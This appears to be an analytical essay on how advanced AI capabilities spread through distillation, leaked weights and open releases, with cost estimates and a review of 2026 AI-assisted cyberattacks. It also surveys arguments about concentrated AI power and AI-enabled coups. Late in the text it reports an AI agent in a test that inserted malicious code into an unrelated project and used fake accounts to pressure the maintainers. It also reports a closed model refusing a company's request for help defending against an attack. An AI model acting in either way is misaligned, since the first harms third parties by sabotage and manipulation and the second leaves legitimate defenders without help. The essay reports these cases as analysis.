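If the leaders' effective computing power, counting both hardware and better methods, grows tenfold a year, a threefold saving in computing power equals 5.7 months of their progress and a twofold saving equals 3.6 months. If growth is only fivefold, a threefold saving equals 8.2 months. These growth rates and savings are illustrative, and the resulting estimates are probably too high, because a company cut off from Claude would find substitutes. It could distil from open-weight models or pay human experts to write solutions, which Beren thinks Chinese companies could arrange quickly. Even so, distillation could plausibly account for months of catching up.

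Closed developers can slow distillation by checking who their customers are, detecting suspicious patterns and hiding their models' reasoning. New safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, according to early results from Anthropic in October, reported by EconoTimes. Even so, 1% of the traffic attributed to Moonshot would be 230,000 exchanges, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Altering outputs so that they teach a student model less seems a weak protection on its own. As the title of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* indicates, further training can undo much of the effect. Not offering a model at all, as Anthropic chose with Mythos Preview, is a stronger protection.

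### Leaked and stolen weights

Someone who obtains a model's weights has the whole model and doesn't need to train one. Sokhansanj objects to calling distillation "model theft" because a distiller never sees the weights and gets only an approximation of the model's behaviour.

Meta's LLaMA is the best-known case of leaked model weights. In February 2023 Meta announced a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on the forum 4chan. Within days a programmer had written software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Stanford researchers then showed how to turn the smallest one into a usable assistant for under $600, by training it on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Anyone with the leaked files could do the same. Meta asked websites to remove the weights but couldn't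 recall them, and in July it released the next version openly.

Meta's weak point was sending the file to many people. The French company Mistral had a similar problem in January 2024, when an employee of an early customer leaked one of its older models. Anthropic's partners use Mythos as a service and never receive its weights, so a dishonest partner could misuse or distil the model but couldn't publish it.

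Thieves would have to take the file from the developer or its cloud provider. Besides the usual security measures, the developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A 1.56-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3's, takes about 35 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second and 144 days at 1 megabit per second. The slower rate would still be enough for thousands of customers reading text, and it would give security staff time to notice a theft, but it wouldn't stop an insider who can remove the limit.

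### Weights that developers give away

Voluntary release is the simplest route and reaches the most people. Hugging Face's page for *GLM-5.3* shows over 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions made for smaller machines. Axios reports that Z.ai had held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, while a few security partners got early access.

Only the developer, or a government with power over it, can close this route, and only for future models. Company policies change quickly. Epoch AI notes that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in July 2024 calling open-source AI "the Path Forward", and that Meta was later said to be planning a closed model. Baidu did the reverse, opening its ERNIE 4.5 model after R1.

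Others can also continue the training of published weights, and Z.ai's own work shows how much this can add. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2, with the same base model. Besides the gains on ExploitBench and CyberGym, Z.ai reports these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, hard command-line tasks | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Marathon, long software projects | 19.4 | 42.5 |
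| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| Agents' Last Exam, varied professional tasks | 23.8 | 28.5 |

The largest gains are on long tasks in software and exploitation, where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Gains on expert questions and general professional work are much smaller. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports a score of 51 on Artificial Analysis's general index, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports 60, although the index may have changed in between.

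Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a larger and more varied set of practice environments. Z.ai nevertheless calls the cyber ability "emergent", which suggests a side effect. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gain. If Anthropic's attribution is right, Z.ai was also collecting Claude's answers between the two releases, and may have used them in the same post-training.

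GLM-5.2's weights were public throughout those two months. Another company with comparable practice environments, skill and computing power could have attempted the same improvement, and it would not have had to announce the result.

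## How to work out who can afford to train and run such a model

Someone who wants the capability of Kimi K3.1 Pro may face three costs: training such a model, running one copy, and running enough copies to serve many users or attack many targets at once. Published weights remove the training cost, but everyone who runs the model still has to pay for chips.

### Training

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token: two to make the prediction, and roughly four to work out how each weight should change. A copy of Moonshot's model page on Hugging Face lists 104 billion active weights for Kimi K3, the same as for K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as Kimi K2, 15.5 trillion, the first training run took

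`6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion = about 9.7 × 10^24 operations`

An H100, an older Nvidia accelerator, does perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a well-organised training run, so the job needs about 6.7 million chip-hours. The cloud company Hyperstack rents H100s for $2 an hour each, so the run would cost about $13 million. With 10,000 chips, it would take four weeks.

The actual cost was probably several times higher. Moonshot probably used more data for a model almost three times the size of K2, and some Chinese developers use more computing power on experiments than on the final run. Post-training costs extra. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, made with "substantially larger post-training compute" and reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. Many large companies could still pay ten times $13 million, but skilled staff,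 practice environments and access to thousands of linked chips are probably harder to get.

The next step up costs far more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) relays a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. If active weights and training tokens both grew in proportion to size, computation would grow with the square of the size, and the $13 million run would cost about $170 million. This is a guess based on a rumour, but it gives an idea of how quickly the cost of training a leading model rises.

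### The memory for one copy

K3.1 Pro uses only 104 billion weights for each token, so it needs about a twenty-seventh of the computation of a model that used all 2.8 trillion. Its memory needs are not reduced in the same way. The router may pick different experts for the next token, and all of them have to be ready. At four bits per weight, the sum is

`2.8 trillion × 4 bits / 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes`

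K3 doesn't fit in the memory of eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes each, which hold 1,536 gigabytes in total. When Hyperstack downloaded it, the weights came to 1,561 gigabytes, or nearly 4.5 bits per weight. At 4 bits per weight, they would take 1,400 gigabytes, but the published format, MXFP4, adds a shared scaling factor for each group of 32 weights, and some layers use 16-bit numbers. Spheron, another cloud company, calculates that eight B200 chips fall about 25 gigabytes short.

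| Nvidia chips | Total memory | Left after loading K3 | Rental price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s, 192 GB each | 1,536 GB | None, 25 GB short | Won't load |
| 8 B300s, 288 GB each | 2,304 GB | 743 GB | About $72 an hour |
| 16 B200s | 3,072 GB | 1,511 GB | No price found |
| 32 H100s, 80 GB each | 2,560 GB | 999 GB | $64 an hour |

The leftover memory has to hold the attention cache and other working data for every conversation in progress. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, warns that K3 "can barely fit" in a single machine with eight B300s. Runpod, which charges the $72, fits a context of 128,000 tokens on such a machine, about an eighth of what the model supports. The setup guide for Moonshot AI's K3 recommends several machines "for real production traffic".

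K3's figures should roughly apply to K3.1 Pro, which has the same total size. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, is labelled "8-bit precision". If every weight took eight bits, the model would need 2,800 gigabytes and wouldn't fit on eight B300s. More likely, the label reflects four-bit weights packed in pairs into bytes. It's worth checking the file sizes before renting hardware, since they would show which is correct.

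At these prices, running a private copy all year costs about $560,000 on H100s or $630,000 on B300s. A medium-sized company or a well-organised criminal group could afford that, and either could rent the machines for a day for less than $2,000. Buying the chips makes sense only for someone who will keep them in use for years. People with less money can compress the weights further or keep some of them in slower memory, but this reduces the model's quality or speed.

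### Paying by the token

Most users don't need their own copy. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 companies selling access to K3 in October, with output from $9 per million tokens. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI, even though K3.1 Pro's weights are free.

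A private machine at $72 an hour has to do a lot of work to beat $10 per million tokens:

`$72 / $10 = 7.2 million tokens an hour, or 2,000 a second`

It has to keep this up day and night. The target is somewhat lower if the work involves a lot of input, since the service charges for that too. vLLM reports 370 tokens a second for a single user on 16 chips, with a helper model that predicts several tokens ahead. One person working alone would therefore pay many times the service price. A private copy is worthwhile for an organisation with many users or agents running at once, or for someone who values privacy enough to pay for idle chips. An attacker may well be in the second group, because a company that sells access by the token can inspect requests and close accounts.

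### What an attack costs in AISI's tests

AISI measured how far models got and also worked out what its July tests would cost at the developers' advertised prices. A run on a cyber range could use up to 100 million tokens. For short tasks, the comparison includes only those that both models solved every time.

| What the money buys | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run | Claude Opus 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46 |
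| One range run | Claude Opus 4.5, about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 |
| One short task | Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
| One short task | Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 |

The short tasks give the fairer comparison, because both models finished the same work. On the range, GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the attack and V4-Pro did worse, so $46 and $1.19 bought incomplete attacks. A buyer who wants a finished one should look at

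`cost per success = cost per run / share of runs that succeed`

Faisal reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful run in AISI's December tests. The figure is second-hand and ambiguous. The model finished three of ten runs on the easiest of the new ranges. If the $42 already includes the cost of the failures, each run cost about $12.60. If it is the average cost of a run that succeeded, and failed runs cost as much, an attacker would spend $140 for each success. Both estimates are rough because, with so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even so, the model fees for a complete attack on a small simulated network are probably in the tens or hundreds of dollars.

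For its July prices, AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, and it notes that real computing costs may differ from the advertised prices. A developer can also sell below cost to win customers, or raise prices later. The figures exclude the cost of the people who build the harness and choose the targets, and of private hardware for an attacker who wants to avoid a hosted service. A criminal may also be unable to buy the $85 run on Opus, because Anthropic may block the requests.

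Small differences in price add up when someone runs many copies. Ten thousand range runs would cost $850,000 with Opus, $460,000 with GLM-5.2 and $11,900 with V4-Pro. A cheap, mediocre model could therefore suit an attacker who tries thousands of poorly defended networks and needs only a few successes.

Spending more on one target also helps, but with diminishing returns. In a separate study of running budgets, AISI found that success rates rise by about the same amount each time the number of tokens doubles. If each doubling added five percentage points, ten times the budget would add about 17 points and a hundred times the budget about 33. Two people with the same free weights can therefore get quite different results, depending on what they can spend. Runs in that study cost only about $10 on average at a limit of 50 million tokens.

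### More companies reach each level, and the leaders move on

Training also gets cheaper every year, so a capability that only a few companies can create now will later be within reach of many. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this doesn't necessarily let the others catch up. They write a model's performance as

`performance = f_a(f_h(investment))`

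Here f_h converts dollars into arithmetic operations and improves as chips get better, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves as training methods get better. As a result, reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the **access effect**. A fixed budget also buys a better model each year, which they call the **performance effect**. The largest investors benefit from the performance effect as much as anyone, so they reach new levels first while others are still reaching the old ones.

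The access effect can be fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. This is close to the 3.6-fold a year implied by the trends Pilz and colleagues cite, in which computation per dollar doubled every two years and better methods halved the computation needed every nine months. At 3.6-fold a year, the cost of training a $100 million model would fall to $1 million in just over three and a half years. Language models may follow a different rate, although one company claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for a tenth of its original training cost.

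The formula used to convert distillation's saving in computation into months also gives the delay for a company with a smaller budget, if the ratio of the two budgets replaces the saving. Assuming again that the leaders' effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company with a tenth of their budget would trail by 12 months. The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured would mean the leaders spend only two to four times as much as their open-weight rivals. If the real ratio is higher, as seems likely given how short of chips Moonshot has been, efficiency alone can't explain how quickly the rivals catch up. Distillation, published research and the closed companies' habit of holding back finished models would have to account for some of it.

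Events in 2026 fit the performance effect fairly well, since closed models had improved further by the time K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's score on Epoch AI's general index was rising by 25 points a year and Moonshot's by 13.8. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's figure drops to 18.1, so the estimate depends heavily on one model.

The access effect lowered costs much faster than the theory's gradual decline would suggest. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, the cost of having a model at that level immediately fell from that of a training run to that of renting the hardware to run it. Pilz and colleagues allow for this, and also point out that a lead matters less when performance has a ceiling. For example, once a cheap model can find and exploit the flaws in an old, unpatched server, a better model gives an attacker little extra advantage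 against that server.

### Who has the chips

When two companies can download the same weights, the one with more chips can run more copies, and run them faster. scaling01 makes this point about a contest between two countries, one with a million of the latest Nvidia accelerators and the other with older ones. By the memory calculation, a million B300s could hold 125,000 copies of K3, while a million H100s in Hyperstack's configuration could hold about 31,000. A small company could fit ten copies on 80 B300s. Each copy can work on several tasks at once, but the ratios stay the same. This difference could matter more than a few months' lead in capability when searching all the world's important software for flaws.

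Governments can influence who gets the chips. In November, TechNode carried a report that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion AI chip lease with Tencent, the Chinese internet company, under American pressure. At Runpod's price, that sum would rent enough eight-chip machines to run about 11,000 copies of the model for a year, and a customer of that size would expect a discount. Such controls are much better at limiting large fleets than single copies, because anyone refused by one cloud company can look for eight chips elsewhere.

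Chinese companies also have a domestic chip supplier, Huawei. It announced that K3.1 Pro runs on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Huawei chips. Neither report gives the number of chips available, so they are weak evidence of how far Huawei can make up for a shortage of Nvidia chips.

### The few companies that publish weights

Free access depends on somebody else paying for the training. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4-Pro and the Kimi models come from three companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. scaling01 lists four leading Chinese laboratories, these three and Alibaba. American companies publish weights too, but Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS are far smaller.

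These companies publish their models for business reasons, which can change. According to the technology blog Interconnected, Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed and switched to open weights after that model attracted few users. Openness then brought publicity and investors, and let other companies serve customers Moonshot didn't have the chips to serve. If Moonshot had plenty of chips and a famous name, it would gain less from giving its models away. It may also soon have public shareholders to satisfy. Alibaba has already tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud.

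A company can also publish the weights and restrict what others do with them. Under K3's licence, a business with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it sells access to the model. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company exceeds it. Companies can still use the model internally for free. K3.1 Pro has its own custom licence, so a large host should read the terms before offering the model. Licence terms like these restrict businesses that follow the law, but they don't stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

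The American government may also find these agreements easier to restrict than downloads. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat a plain download as a transfer of information, which the government may have no power to prohibit. A contract with Moonshot is much more clearly a transaction, and sanctions or Commerce Department rules could block it. American customers could then lose hosted access to a Kimi model while its weights remained online.

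If all the leading publishers stopped, existing copies would keep working and other companies could train them further. But the best open-weight model would fall another month behind each month until another company chose to publish. That company would need skill and chips, but less money each year. At the rate Pilz and colleagues found for image recognition, the $13 million training run would cost less than $4 million after one year.

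## How to check forecasts of harm against what followed release

Anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3 since about the end of August 2026, and a well-organised criminal group can afford to run it. In April, several people had predicted what would happen if attackers got abilities like those of Claude Mythos. The events of the autumn provide a first, rough check on those forecasts. The check is rough because the forecasts were vague and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

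### The forecasts of April 2026

Nathan Lambert, who doubted the warnings, later went back to see what people had said. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes three forecasts from the four days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Forecaster | Date | Condition | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, announcing Project Glasswing | 7 April | Such capabilities spread to people who aren't committed to using them safely | Fallout for economies, public safety and national security that "could be severe" |
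| Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI | 9 April | Attackers have Mythos | "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits for essentially all the software on Earth", and "chaos" |
| Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast | 10 April | Mythos falls into the hands of criminals or hostile states | "an actual disaster" |

None of these quotations contains a deadline, a number or a definition of disaster. Anthropic's is the most cautious, and no outcome could refute its claim that the fallout "could" be severe. Anthropic predicted more firmly that the capabilities would spread before long, and they did.

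Wiblin and Mowshowitz were more definite, but they were talking about Mythos itself, when almost all the flaws it had found were still secret. Mowshowitz's forecast is the easiest to check because he gave a mechanism. He expected attackers to have a huge supply of zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed.

Lambert's April article in Interconnects, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, is less dismissive than its title suggests. It calls the case of an open-weight Mythos "more nuanced" than earlier scares because the world's computer systems are already weak. Lambert wrote that much depended on what Mythos could really do and on the state of the systems it would act on.

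### Lambert's test

By October Lambert thought the warnings had proved wrong. He argued that GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for over a month, had crossed the threshold that Mythos represented. If the warnings were right, severe harm should have followed, but he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos's own weights had leaked in April. He thought such a leak would have caused clearly more security incidents by speeding up existing trends, without a sudden jump in risk.

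Making a vague warning testable was useful. The premise about GLM-5.3's level is roughly right for exploiting flaws but weaker for attack skills overall, where the model was further behind.

The verdict also came very early. Attackers need time to learn to use a new model, and victims often discover or announce a breach long after it happens. In June, after the release of GLM-5.2, a consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks weren't very good. He said criminals were eager to use AI at scale but mostly lacked the skill.

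Bayes' rule gives an idea of how little a few quiet weeks should change anyone's mind:

`new odds = old odds × P(no severe harm seen, if the warning is right) / P(no severe harm seen, if it is wrong)`

Suppose someone thinks the warnings have a 50% chance of being right, and that severe harm has a 30% chance of becoming public within five weeks if they are right and a 2% chance if they are wrong. Five weeks with no publicly known severe harm would multiply the odds that the warnings are right by 0.70/0.98, which lowers the 50% only to 42%. If the chances over a full year are 90% and 5%, a year with no such harm would lower the 50% to about 10%. These percentages are invented, but anyone who thinks attackers need months to adapt will get a similar contrast between five weeks and a year.

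A bigger problem is that the test doesn't match the claim about April. GLM-5.3 was announced on 14 August, according to Axios, and Z.ai's two-week delay puts the release of its weights about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had spent that time using Mythos to find and fix flaws. Someone who stole Mythos in April would have faced software that still had those flaws. GLM-5.3 can therefore show whether a model of this kind is survivable after months of preparation, but not whether it would have been survivable without any.

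### "Black October" and the revision

A series of alarming disclosures followed soon after Lambert's verdict. *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that some security experts named the month "Black October". It also describes growing fears of a "hackpocalypse", in which hackers with AI could disable large parts of the internet.

The most serious disclosure concerned PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers using AI models had found two flaws in it, together known as php2shell, that were about ten years old. On 21 October the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had seen nobody exploiting them. Five days later it listed them as actively exploited and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems (Lake, 2026, *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane*).

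*The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 23 October 2026) concluded that the disaster predicted earlier in the year was real but looked different from what people might have imagined. That description fits php2shell, where researchers rather than criminals found and published the flaws, and attackers then began exploiting them before everyone had installed the fix.

Lambert published a partial revision on 30 October. He "largely" stood by the earlier argument but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works, and gave more credit to people who had warned soberly of a period of instability. He took reports that incident responders were under strain as a sign that the system was working.

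Lambert also discusses an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He points out that an attacker would still have to set up such a page and get victims to visit it, so the exploit is only one step towards harm. But criminals routinely lure people to malicious pages, so the remaining steps are a weak barrier. The experiment is strong evidence that open-weight models can now be used to build a serious exploit.

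The revised position is more reasonable than the original but harder to test. If "fine" includes a costly upheaval across the software industry, the revised position overlaps with what some of the people Lambert criticised had expected.

### What the autumn's numbers measure

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), nevertheless warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents.

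Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no figure for the rise. The two November statements can both be true. AI-assisted attacks may multiply while total attacks grow much less, if people who used to break in by hand now use AI agents. Exploitation can also grow, but much more slowly than the discovery of new flaws.

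The NCSC reported that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software designed for authorised security testing that lets a model carry out attacks. The agency found these tools fast, thorough and cheap to run at scale, but so noisy that defenders could easily detect them. They exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

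Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures don't show how many, or whether the increase began before GLM-5.3's weights came out. One break-in at a shared supplier can also lead many companies to file reports.

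The FBI issued a broader warning on 5 December, saying that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). A warning that infrastructure was targeted does not establish whether the attacks succeeded or how much damage they did.

Figures for software flaws are the easiest to misread. By mid-November, companies and researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that the share of vulnerabilities attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

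At a steady share of 1.4%, 100,000 flaws include 1,400 that were exploited, while the 2025 total includes fewer than 700. Defenders therefore had twice as many exploited flaws to deal with, in a shorter period. The count for 2026 may still grow, because attackers sometimes start to exploit a flaw long after its disclosure.

The other 98.6% largely reflect defensive work, since a flaw usually enters the count because somebody reported it so that the software's makers could fix it. Horne noted that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in October. Those flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and an attacker could have found them first. A rising count can therefore mean that software is getting safer, if users install the fixes before attackers study them. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake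 that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit but hasn't sped up defenders' work. He thinks the imbalance may be temporary, since AI could eventually install patches automatically.

### Which models the attackers used

Even a clear rise in AI-assisted attacks would not show that open weights caused it. The attackers might have used a closed model through an ordinary account, a stolen account or a reseller. Few of the autumn's incidents can be attributed to either kind of model.

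| Incident | Model reported | What it says about open weights |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 companies breached, from 25 September | DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code | Open and closed models both contributed, in unknown shares |
| European Commission compromised, October | None named, reportedly through the framework Artex | Can't be assigned |
| Accounts at the coding platform OpenCode breached, October | An unnamed autonomous agent | Can't be assigned |
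| Exploitation of php2shell, by 26 October | None named for the attackers | Can't be assigned |
| Suspected theft of billions in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, October | None named | No reported link to AI |

The first case is the best documented. Over a few weeks, one hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, and the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. Using the models cost about $5,000, or $50 per breach, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), which relays Reuters reporting. AISI's simulated attacks had suggested a similar cost.

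This campaign is good evidence that cheap, automated attacks now work on real companies. GLM-5.3 wasn't among the models reported, so we can't infer much about it from this campaign. The hacker paid for tokens, which suggests that even the DeepSeek model ran as a hosted service and not on private hardware. Anthropic's control over Claude did not stop the hacker from using it. Nobody has published how the agents divided the work, so it is unclear whether either model could have done it alone.

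The NCSC attributes the low cost of attacks to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models without the developer's permission. It doesn't estimate how much each contributes, which is a serious gap in the public record because the remedies differ. Withholding weights doesn't stop resellers. Developers can close resellers' accounts, but that doesn't affect models people have downloaded.

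Identifying the model used in an attack will probably remain difficult. A victim's logs show what an agent did and may identify a framework such as Artex, but they may not show which model the agent used. The developer of a closed model can search its own records for the activity, but no provider has records of what a downloaded model did. Investigators are therefore more likely to identify closed models, and a count of confirmed cases will understate the role of open ones.

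The record of open models in defence is incomplete, but it includes a documented case. When an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face in July, the company first turned to a closed model, which refused to help because of its safeguards. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, which helped fend off the attack.

Some events in the coverage of Black October have no bearing on Lambert's test, because they involved closed models run by their developers or official testers. During an AISI test in July, for instance, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainers. The maintainers refused, and AISI reported no real-world harm. In another case, Anthropic first said that a Claude model had bypassed a paywall to reach election data in Georgia, then confirmed that the model had used a public website.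 First reports of AI incidents can be wrong about what happened as well as about which model was responsible.

### What would count against each side

Mythos-like exploitation skills reached the public within five months, and AI-assisted attacks rose soon afterwards. This timing gives the warnings some support, but GLM-5.3 was only one of several changes. Kimi K3's weights had come out in late July, attackers had adopted new frameworks, and closed models had improved.

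Only part of Mowshowitz's mechanism has been borne out. AI did uncover a large number of unknown flaws, but in the public record the people using it to find them were mostly researchers and software makers, and the attackers the NCSC observed used weaknesses that were already known. Skilled attackers could be keeping zero-day exploits secret, and their victims might not know they have been attacked.

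Lambert can fairly say that no publicly confirmed disaster had followed from GLM-5.3. The record fits his "acceleration" better than "chaos". It doesn't support the stronger claim that an open Mythos in April would have been fine, because nobody has observed what happens when attackers have such a model and defenders have had no head start. The evidence fits rather well with the position of Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is that criminals with open models may do billions of dollars of damage, but society can see and respond to that harm, as it could not with a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI.

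Kimi K3.1 Pro offers a better test than GLM-5.3 did, because AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5 at carrying out attacks from start to finish. Its weights have been public only since 4 November. If a year passes without a large rise in losses or a long failure of essential services, that should count heavily against the forecasts of disaster. This evidence would be weaker if closed models had blocked most of the attacks, or if organisations had made unusual efforts to prepare, since the forecasts might then have helped to prevent the harm they predicted.

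The strongest evidence against Lambert's view would be a prolonged failure of hospitals, payments or electricity that investigators traced to an open-weight model, especially if the attackers couldn't have done the same with a closed one. Widespread use of zero-day exploits by ordinary criminals would also count against it, even without one major failure. So would firm evidence that an open model had made the suspected Binance theft possible.

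In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years. The FBI's warning suggests that such attempts are already under way somewhere in the world, so counting a failed attempt would make the forecast too easy to fulfil. A stricter version would require an attack that interrupts an essential service in Britain by November 2028, with published evidence of what the AI did and which model the attackers used.

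## How to weigh concentration against wide availability

AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn of 2026, which is a reason to keep powerful models in few hands, although nobody knows how many of the attacks used open weights. But the few who hold a model can misuse it too, and they have more power over everyone else if they don't share it. Adding holders therefore raises the risk of attacks while reducing the risk from concentrated power. No company or government has yet used AI to take over a country, so arguments about concentrated power rest mostly on assumptions rather than past cases.

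### The case against a few holders

The gravest worry is political. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar reason roughly like this:

1. Anyone who seizes power needs help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, and these people can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do much of their work, and someone could make it loyal to one person.
3. A group with exclusive access to the best AI would also be ahead of everyone else in planning, hacking and weapons design.
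4. Exclusive control of advanced AI therefore makes it easier for a small group to seize power.

The second premise matters most, and it concerns future systems, since today's models can break into networks but can't replace an army. Someone can accept the whole argument and still doubt that open weights are the remedy. A president planning a coup already has soldiers and can get far more chips than any citizen, so free copies of the same model would do little to reduce the president's advantage.

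Commercial dependence is a more ordinary problem. NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, says the market for AI models may tend towards monopoly because models are expensive to train but cheap to copy. A successful company can therefore put its income into better models and drive out competitors. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, gives an example of what a leading supplier can do. In the early summer of 2026, Anthropic drew criticism for a policy that could silently worsen its product's answers to users who seemed to be training rival AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy, but Konwinski objects that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

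Customers can switch to a competitor, and contracts or competition law can forbid hidden changes to a model. This works only while several suppliers are about equally good. Open weights protect customers more firmly because, as AISI notes, a provider can't change or withdraw a model that customers already run themselves.

More than 200 companies and organisations signed a letter supporting open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. It argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers. Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia and Amazon, for instance, sell the chips and computing time needed to run them. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia benefits when the work is spread over many firms too weak to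 design their own chips. A commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong, though, and Artzi accepts that having many models may reduce the concentration of power. OpenAI and Google also signed, although their best models are closed, so signing evidently didn't commit companies to publishing their own weights.

Safety research by outsiders also suffers when few people hold the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) says that how much it suffers depends on the kind of research. Testers can often manage with an ordinary paid service. Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour need to train it further, and those who study its internal workings need nearly full access. AISI says that some of its transparency research requires weights.

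A developer could give trusted researchers this access without publishing anything. Seger and colleagues add that many outside researchers lack the computing power to run the largest models anyway. But they also warn that a company that grants access can steer what its critics study.

### The case against wide availability

Seger and colleagues argue that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, "at least not initially". They expect such models to help people attack critical infrastructure or build biological weapons. Anyone can remove a published model's safeguards and train it further for harmful work, and nobody can undo the publication. Since other forms of access provide many of the same benefits, they conclude that the risk isn't worth taking until society is better prepared.

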